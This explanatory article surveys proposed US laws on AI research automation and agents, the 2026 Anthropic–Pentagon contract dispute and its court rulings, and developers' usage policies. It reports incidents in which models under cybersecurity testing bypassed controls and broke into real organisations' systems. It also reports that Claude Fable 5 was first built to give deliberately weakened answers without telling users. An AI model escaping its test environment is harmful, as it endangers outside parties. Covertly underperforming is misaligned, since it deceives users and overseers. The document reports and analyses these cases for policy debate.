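# Legal limits on AI that speeds up research or acts on its own, and who should set them

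## What is to be limited, and who can write the limit

Legal limits on advanced AI determine which systems a company may build and what anyone may do with them. Legislatures took up the subject in 2026 because of two kinds of system. One can do AI research itself. The other, the AI agent, uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Lawmakers, companies and scholars disagree about whether limits on these systems can be worded precisely enough to enforce, and about whether the wording should come from public bodies or from developers' contracts with their customers. California, New York and Illinois have AI safety statutes. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering several bills but had passed none of the main ones.

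### AI that does research and AI that acts

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, which divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. AI research automation means handing over some or all of this work to AI systems. Part of it is already routine. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, with engineers supplying a goal and leaving the method to the model. In research, Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it still fell well short of them in judging which goals were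 worth pursuing. Because automation comes in degrees, a law against it has to specify the degree it prohibits.

The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build their own, with little or no human work. Supporters of a ban fear that small faults in a model's behaviour could grow from one generation to the next until people lose control of the systems. Definitions of the term differ in ways that would matter in court. Anthropic uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, so a single generation built without human help would be enough. An article in the National Law Review describes successive generations arriving "at ever faster speeds", which implies several generations and increasing speed. Neither definition covers the situation Anthropic thinks most likely, where AI does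 most of the work while people still set the direction and judge the results. A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would not restrict that situation, although Anthropic expects it to speed up development considerably.

A system that can propose a hypothesis, write the analysis code, run the experiment and interpret the results in AI research could do the same in a cancer laboratory or a physics department, and Anthropic expects this transfer to the rest of science. A limit on models that are good at AI research would therefore also apply to models that are good at finding drugs, often because they are the same models. In a statement from ITIF (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the Washington technology think tank, argued against a proposed ban on more capable AI because such systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. He is right that the capabilities overlap,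 but his statement is a press reaction and does not estimate how much progress would be lost.

Legislators' language can blur the difference between building the next AI model and making a scientific discovery. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, would have a federal body track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models to drive scientific breakthroughs". Only the model-building is the bill's concern. A drafter could make this clear by limiting the use of AI to build frontier models, which would leave out a chemist who uses AI for research. The text also has to identify which AI models it covers, because a hospital team that trains a small network to read scans is developing AI too.

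Agents raise a different difficulty because, when nobody approves each step, the person who set the task may not have intended a harmful act, or even known about it. The National Law Review article points out that most existing governance frameworks assume that a human can observe, evaluate and intervene. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu, a California Democrat, described a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", and gave financial transactions, transport systems and cyber operations as examples. Automated research relies heavily on agents, so the two subjects overlap, but some agents, such as one that handles refunds for a shop, do no AI research.

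Most of the current American bills respond to accidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which Claude models under test had entered the systems of real organisations through an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic later raised the count to four. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026),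 and FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists Meta among the companies with incidents to disclose. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, but after longer study it found recklessness and biased reasoning in the models themselves. A law requiring better-sealed test environments would address the operational failures but only part of the problem with the models.

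Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a bill that would set security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders that Congress could not rely on the companies' "risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting", FedScoop reported.

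### Prohibited, conditional, permitted

A legal limit sorts things into three classes: prohibited, conditional and permitted. American pharmacists, for example, may not sell heroin to anyone, may sell most antibiotics only to a customer with a prescription, and may sell aspirin to anyone. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would prohibit some AI systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make release conditional, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A model that drafts emails, an example from the National Law Review article, would fall in the permitted class and need little beyond ordinary oversight.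 Legislatures rarely list what they permit. Anything they leave out of the other two classes stays lawful, including systems left out because of a gap in a definition.

The classes leave open whether the limit depends on what a system can do or on what somebody does with it. The European Union's rule on electric bicycles is a capability limit. A bicycle whose motor keeps assisting above 25 kilometres an hour generally counts as a motor vehicle, with the paperwork that follows, even if its owner always rides slowly. The ban on holding a phone while driving is a use limit, because the phone itself is legal and the offence is holding it at the wheel.

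One test for superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is whether a system "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human ones across a broad range of tasks. This is a limit on capability, so a developer could breach it before any customer used the system. Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act is mostly about use. According to *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), the bill covers the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance.

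A capability limit can apply before any harm occurs, but it blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones, which is Castro's complaint. A use limit allows the harmless uses but depends on someone detecting the forbidden ones. The National Law Review article proposes sorting systems by how independently they operate and requiring documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. This approach falls between a capability limit and a use limit, because independence depends partly on the model's abilities and partly on the permissions its operator grants, which can differ between deployments of the same model.

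### Rules and standards

A road authority can post a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or it can tell motorists to drive reasonably. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of how legislators should choose between them, distinguishes the two by when their content is determined. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court decides, for example, whether driving at 45 in heavy rain was reasonable.

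Rules typically take more work to write, because the authority has to study the road before it can settle on a number. Standards tend to take more work to apply, because every driver has to decide what speed is "reasonable" in the conditions, and every judge has to decide it again. As a simplification, let W be the extra work of writing the rule, a the extra work of applying the standard once, and n the number of times it is applied. The rule takes less work overall when n × a is greater than W. If the study takes 1,000 hours and each judgement about reasonableness takes one, the rule saves work overall after 1,000 judgements.

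Kaplow also argues that when people can find out cheaply what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act. But a rule can get individual cases wrong. A flat speed limit of 50 forbids a harmless 55 on an empty road at dawn and allows a dangerous 50 in fog. Setting separate limits for clear weather and fog would avoid some of these errors, but Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether its content is set before or after people act.

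This arithmetic gives different results for the two kinds of AI system. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could afford to examine each one against a loose standard such as "meaningful human oversight". Agents act in enormous numbers for customers who have no legal department, which favours plain rules. But a standard that courts must define does little good if the first case follows an irreversible accident, and rules have to be rewritten, at further cost, when the technology changes. The National Law Review article warns that technical rules quickly fall behind a technology that improves itself. It proposes naming conduct that must not occur, such as a system escaping its permitted environment or misleading the people who oversee it, and letting each firm show how it prevents this.

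Drafters can also put a standard in the law and have an agency turn it into a rule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Meaningful human oversight is the standard, and CAISI would turn it into a rule by specifying the levels. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research, although the passage they quote contains no such ban.

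### Four places to put a limit

The same sentence, say "no model may build its successor without human approval", has very different force depending on the document that contains it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree | The legislature; courts can strike it down | Agencies and prosecutors; private parties where the statute lets them sue |
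| Agency regulation | An agency, using power that a statute gives it | Everyone whom the statute places under the agency | The agency, by a set procedure; the legislature can override it | The agency, through penalties, orders and the courts |
| Contract | The parties, usually developer and customer | The parties | The parties, by agreement | Either party, by suing or by ending the deal |
| Usage policy | The developer | Customers who accept its terms | The developer, usually alone | The developer, by restricting or closing accounts |

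An agency's powers depend on the statute that grants them. The Whitesides bill would let CAISI monitor automated research and ask developers for internal figures, while the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set limits on how fast capabilities grow. When no statute fits, officials use one written for another purpose. The Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu's own bill would authorise the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown directly.

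Contracts bind only those who sign them. The summer's accidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so customer terms did not apply to them or help Hugging Face. In Anthropic's cases, the relevant contract was with the outside firm that built the test environments. Anthropic has since set requirements that such partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Rival developers could also make binding agreements with one another. The legislators behind the three state statutes, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, have called for a jointly negotiated agreement on the pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them insisting that it would not replace government action.

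A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a developer's models. It places no limit on the developer, whose promises about its own conduct appear in safety policies and public commitments. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and asserts that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up its pledge. That is too strong for OpenAI, which had reported a week earlier that it had paused part of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. But OpenAI chose that pause and could end it without asking anyone. Branch (2026) raises this objection in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, arguing that developers largely decide for themselves how to test models, when to release them and what to disclose.

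A statute overrides a regulation or contract that conflicts with it, and a negotiated contract can override the developer's usage policy. A large customer may insist on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows, even if the policy forbids it. The customer is then limited only by public law and the rest of the contract, which is why the clause was so contentious in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

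## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and at first nobody at the Pentagon treated either restriction as a security problem. While both were in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

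In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) identifies the deal as an "other transaction" agreement, a type of federal contract that falls outside the government's main procurement rules and contains whatever protections the parties negotiate. Claude also reached classified networks through the defence software company Palantir, which, like other such platform partners, had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The military version of this policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over. The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

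### From the first demand to the designation

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy. In an AI strategy memo, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days and to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman takes the second instruction to cover safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

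Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job where a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

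Michael objected to giving a supplier a veto. In a written declaration, he recalled a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy. Even so, commanders who might need an exception at short notice have a fair reason to dislike a term that makes them ask a company for it.

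Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

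Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to make the designation, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

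### Two ways to word the limits

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March Altman had published amended terms on surveillance. OpenAI disclosed only extracts of the agreement and did not identify the type of contract.

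| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | Prohibits two named uses, whether or not the law allows them | Permits any lawful use and refers to existing law and Pentagon policy for the sensitive cases |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Refers to Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons |
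| Interpretation | Anthropic sought to keep the power to enforce the limits | The government decides, at least at first, what the law requires |
| Technical control after delivery | None on Pentagon systems, on the court's findings | Cloud-only access with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff, by OpenAI's account |

Anthropic had the firmer wording but could not detect a breach on Pentagon systems. It could therefore enforce the limits only if it learned of a breach from someone else and then used whatever rights the contract gave it.

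OpenAI accepted softer wording, but says it controls access to the model, runs classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs) and can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. The classifiers could stop a forbidden use as it happens, but they could also block a lawful one. Tillipman points out that the disclosed terms do not settle whether the classifiers or the "any lawful use" clause would then prevail. Hegseth's memo supports giving the clause priority. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". If OpenAI can run the classifiers only while the government tolerates them, they are a weaker protection than its description suggests.

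The amended surveillance clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws". It lists the Fourth Amendment (which restricts government searches), the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. It then provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

The clause's opening reference to applicable laws could either reinforce the prohibition or limit it. Suppose an agency buys the location histories of a million Americans from a data broker, and its lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant. If the reference only reinforces the prohibition, the agency breaks the contract when it uses the model to track those people. If the reference sets the extent of the prohibition, the agency may do so because its lawyers consider the surveillance lawful, and the clause adds nothing to the law. Tillipman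 leans towards the second reading because the other disclosed terms also define their limits by existing law and leave the government to interpret it. That is the more natural reading of a contract built around "any lawful use", though the full text could show otherwise.

OpenAI says the contract ties these references to the laws "as they exist today". That wording could help if Congress later loosened the laws, but it would not obviously help if government lawyers reinterpreted them.

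The word "intentionally" is also ambiguous. An analyst might ask the model to trace a foreign smuggling ring through phone and payment records. In mapping the ring, the model could also produce a profile of the movements and contacts of a woman in Ohio who once rented a flat to one of its members. The clause does not cover this profile if "intentionally" refers to the purpose of the task, but it may if the word extends to results the analyst could have foreseen. Unless the undisclosed text defines "domestic surveillance", each side could defend its own reading.

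Amodei had warned that Claude might collect more than its user intended, and the qualifier may leave such cases outside OpenAI's clause. Agents widen the gap, because one could assemble a file on someone without any person intending it. Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental outputs or require set procedures whenever such an output appears.

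Another part of the amendment is much easier to apply. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. An auditor could check whether the NSA has access without deciding what anyone intended.

Anthropic's wording also has a weak point, the word "mass". Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, asks how much automated surveillance is appropriate and suggests that intelligence agencies may need AI to analyse publicly available information. If an agency ran Claude over the public posts of 10,000 people, its lawyers could dispute that this was mass surveillance, or even surveillance at all. A numerical threshold would settle whether surveillance counted as "mass", but it would also allow surveillance of any smaller group.

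In private, Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer to agreement than their public statements suggested. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the email, in which Michael asked for one remaining change, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with". The effect is uncertain without the full draft, but the phrases plausibly differ when the law does not address a use. Under the original wording, an agency has to point to a law that allows the use, whereas under Michael's it may need to show only that no law forbids it. Amodei complained that surveillance law predates AI and does not address much of what AI can do, so the choice of phrase could decide many cases.

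The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, has proposed similar terms. As Tillipman described it in March 2026, the draft clause would require suppliers to allow their AI to be used for any lawful government purpose, and would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

The draft would therefore govern the model's behaviour as well as the supplier's terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Under the GSA's draft, refusals like these could have put the supplier in breach, depending largely on what "discretionary" means. If no law requires a model to refuse a question about making a virus more contagious, the refusal is arguably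 discretionary, even if it is sensible.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company filed cases in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains that a challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 goes directly to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic contested the other designation, made under an older defence statute, Section 3252, in a federal district court in California, where it also challenged Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. It won in California and lost in Washington, partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

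Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The 2018 Act applies to "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a covered product. Rozenshtein, writing a week before Hegseth's announcement, argued that Congress had designed both laws for foreign adversaries. The government had issued only one earlier order under the 2018 Act, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

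In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 deals with covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access. The government's lawyers offered no rebuttal and argued instead that the company might poison a future model. Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. She added that the risk was not unique to Anthropic, because many other software suppliers could also try to hide something in an update.

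Lin found procedural faults as well. The statute requires considering milder measures, but nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had done so. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government's lawyers also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

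Lin also held that the government had violated the Constitution by denying Anthropic due process, since it gave the company no chance to respond beforehand, and by retaliating against it for protected speech. She relied on the language of the posts and on Michael's memo, which attributed part of the growing risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) note that the ruling was a final judgment and vacated the designation. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

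The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

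Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the Act when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without reviewing each use of Claude separately, and that a chance to object afterwards gave Anthropic enough process.

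The rulings are compatible on the statutes but conflict on speech. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because Section 3252 has narrower wording. On speech, Lin reasoned that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, so the restrictions alone could not explain the punishment. The D.C. majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years, so the advocacy could not explain the punishment, and that the cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept all lawful uses.

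Hegseth's January memo lends some support to the majority's account. It changed what the Pentagon demanded of every AI supplier, which gave the Pentagon a reason to stop buying Claude that had nothing to do with speech. That reason does not explain why a contractor should have to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore most convincing for the sweeping orders of 27 February, which were not at issue in the D.C. case.

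Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the neighboring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The National Law Review article gives the example of a software provider's ability to cut off a customer for not paying, an ordinary commercial power that could now count as a risk. The majority's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI's classifiers, which likewise stop a model from completing certain tasks, if the Pentagon objected to them.

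On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. His forecast rests on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favourable to the executive.

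The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not ban the rest of the government from using it. Officials have also kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company discussed possible collaboration with the White House on Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. Around the same time, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

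## The case for managing without new law

AI research and AI agents already face limits that don't come from AI statutes. Developers set terms for their customers, companies have made safety promises to the White House, and people harmed by an AI system can sue under ordinary law. Those who would rely on these tools disagree about who should hold the power. Some trust the model's developer. The Pentagon wants the final say, within the law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson hopes that any guardrails on AI will be voluntary.

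### Limits that developers write

The developer of a model usually knows more about its risks than a legislator does, because it has tested the model, repaired its faults and seen how people misuse it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, makes this argument in a post on the Pentagon dispute, and adds that a company whose business depends on its models has good reason to find out what could go wrong with them. It wants AI governance to develop through stronger corporate safety frameworks, with public accountability, rather than through "sweeping state control".

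A developer can also turn customers away. Restrictions on how a buyer may use a technology are extremely common, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), and a buyer who dislikes them can go to another supplier. The buyer would have to move abroad to avoid a statute.

Private terms are most useful where conduct is harmful but lawful. An American agency may legally buy location records from phone apps, browsing histories from data brokers and financial records from other firms. The Internet Governance Project explains that, until recently, this data was too bulky and scattered for agencies to do much with. AI can assemble it into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for contract language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused.

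Anthropic's *Usage Policy* fills this gap for ordinary customers by barring them from tracking people without consent, even "through analysis of previously collected data". A police force that used the standard version of Claude to follow a suspect through purchased location records would break the policy even if it broke no law. But Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The agencies best placed to carry out bulk surveillance are therefore among the few customers that can negotiate an exemption.

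### Two developers' terms in practice

Anthropic's policy prohibits some uses outright, such as developing weapons or malware, and allows others, such as screening job applicants, on stated conditions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) likewise prohibit "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and list employment, credit, medicine and law enforcement among those areas. The corresponding contracts are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Business Terms* (undated version).

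| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Building other AI models | Customers may not build competing products or train competing models | Customers may not use outputs to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions |
| Agents | Users must ensure that their agents' actions comply with the policy | Customers answer for all activity under their accounts |
| Human review | A qualified person must review high-risk recommendations about individuals | A person must review high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas |
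| Response to a breach | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination | Suspension or termination, for repeated or material breaches or a credible risk of harm |
| Damages between developer and customer | Generally no more than the last 12 months' fees | Generally no more than the last 12 months' fees |

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a Claude agent that reads 2,000 job applications and rejects most of them. Under Anthropic's policy, someone with relevant training or experience and the authority to change the decision must meaningfully review each rejection before it takes effect. The firm must also tell applicants that it used AI. The conditions are lighter when the result favours the person. Where the law permits, an insurer's agent may pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a refusal first.

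For machinery, the policy requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed or force must come from a controller that does not depend on the model. These terms are precise, and a legislator could copy several of them.

Anthropic's usage policy has no general rule on how long an agent may work alone. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of forbidden conduct, such as using stored credentials to enter another person's account without authorisation. Under the policy, an agent can spend a weekend rewriting a company's accounting software without anyone's approval at any step. The required supervision depends on what the agent's output could do to people, so the requirement limits use rather than autonomy.

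The clauses on building AI are about competition. A start-up may not use Claude to train a weak rival chatbot, but a university that uses it to study training methods probably competes with nobody. Anthropic's terms contain no separate rule against using Claude to build a more capable model. OpenAI's terms let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and to develop models that classify or organise data if they do not distribute those models or sell access to them. These exceptions allow a retailer to build a model that sorts its customer emails, but they have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

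Enforcement can be quick. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the rules, whereas a regulator would usually have to give notice and hear the other side. Rewriting the rules takes longer, but is still faster than passing an act of Congress. Changes to Anthropic's terms generally take effect 30 days after it posts them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured the current usage policy on 21 October 2026, three weeks before it took effect.

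### A limit built into the software

Developers can move faster still by changing the software. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests that could speed up frontier AI development, including requests about distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. In the system card, a document of test results and safety disclosures, Anthropic said it was worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" without adequate safeguards. It expected the classifiers to leave most AI research unaffected.

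In the first version, if a classifier flagged a request, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers found the passage in the 319-page card within hours of its release, and the reaction was fierce, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). "We made the wrong tradeoff," Anthropic told her, and it made the limit visible. In its apps, flagged requests would go to a less capable model, with a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable would receive a refusal with a reason.

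Anthropic had imposed a working limit on AI research when Congress had not. It replaced the hidden version of that limit within 48 hours, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No regulator took part. However, critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed what it was doing.

The classifiers raised the same problem of definition that a statute would. Ready (2026) complained in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic had given examples of frontier development but no clear line. He runs a small travel app and had trained his own model to reorder its search results. He argued that ordinary software companies increasingly do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago, so a developer like him could not tell a bad answer from a restricted one. Making the limit visible let developers tell the two apart but did not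 make the line any clearer.

Anthropic's motives were mixed too. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the company cited both national security and its ban on building competing systems, which it called standard across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks a developer may legitimately refuse to help its competitors. He may be right, but a rule that protects market share will not always restrict the same things as one that protects the public.

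Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made the most serious objection. Goldman quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "allowing themselves, the current top lab" to use the model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Customer terms cannot stop a company from automating its own research, so they restrict the wrong people if that is the main danger.

Rivals can also undo a developer's limits. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The Internet Governance Project accepts that a principled company "can be immediately undercut by a competitor willing to accommodate". It therefore wants legal frameworks that reward meaningful safety standards and protect companies from retaliation, so even this defence of corporate limits depends on some new law.

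### Leaving the decision to the government as customer

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" rests on the view that a software supplier makes military policy without a mandate when it adds its own prohibitions to those in the law. The supplier answers mainly to its shareholders, whereas generals answer to the defence secretary, who answers to an elected president, and courts can strike down unlawful orders.

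OpenAI accepts much of this in its principles for national security partnerships. It argues that "accountable democratic institutions" should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors", and acknowledges that it "is not elected". It believes governments should make the hard choices about force and privacy, as long as they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law.

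The objection to a private veto does not depend on whether Anthropic's two restrictions were wise. A company whose owner opposed helping an ally could use the same kind of restriction to keep its models out of that ally's defence. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would object to that veto, and it is hard to write a principle that allows Anthropic's veto and forbids the other without deciding what military policy should be.

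The Pentagon also has practical reasons. Combat is unpredictable, and a restriction that seemed sensible when the parties signed could block a lawful action in an emergency. Having several suppliers with different terms would make this worse. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If each company brought its own usage policy, a task allowed on one system might be forbidden on another. The Internet Governance Project, which defends Anthropic's right to refuse, agrees that the department has "a legitimate concern" about restrictions built into a model.

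Allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the law permits bulk analysis of purchased data. Under the argument from democracy, Congress has the right to decide whether agencies should do this, but the lack of a ban is weak evidence that voters or legislators approve. Voters and courts also cannot check what they never learn about, and much of this work is classified.

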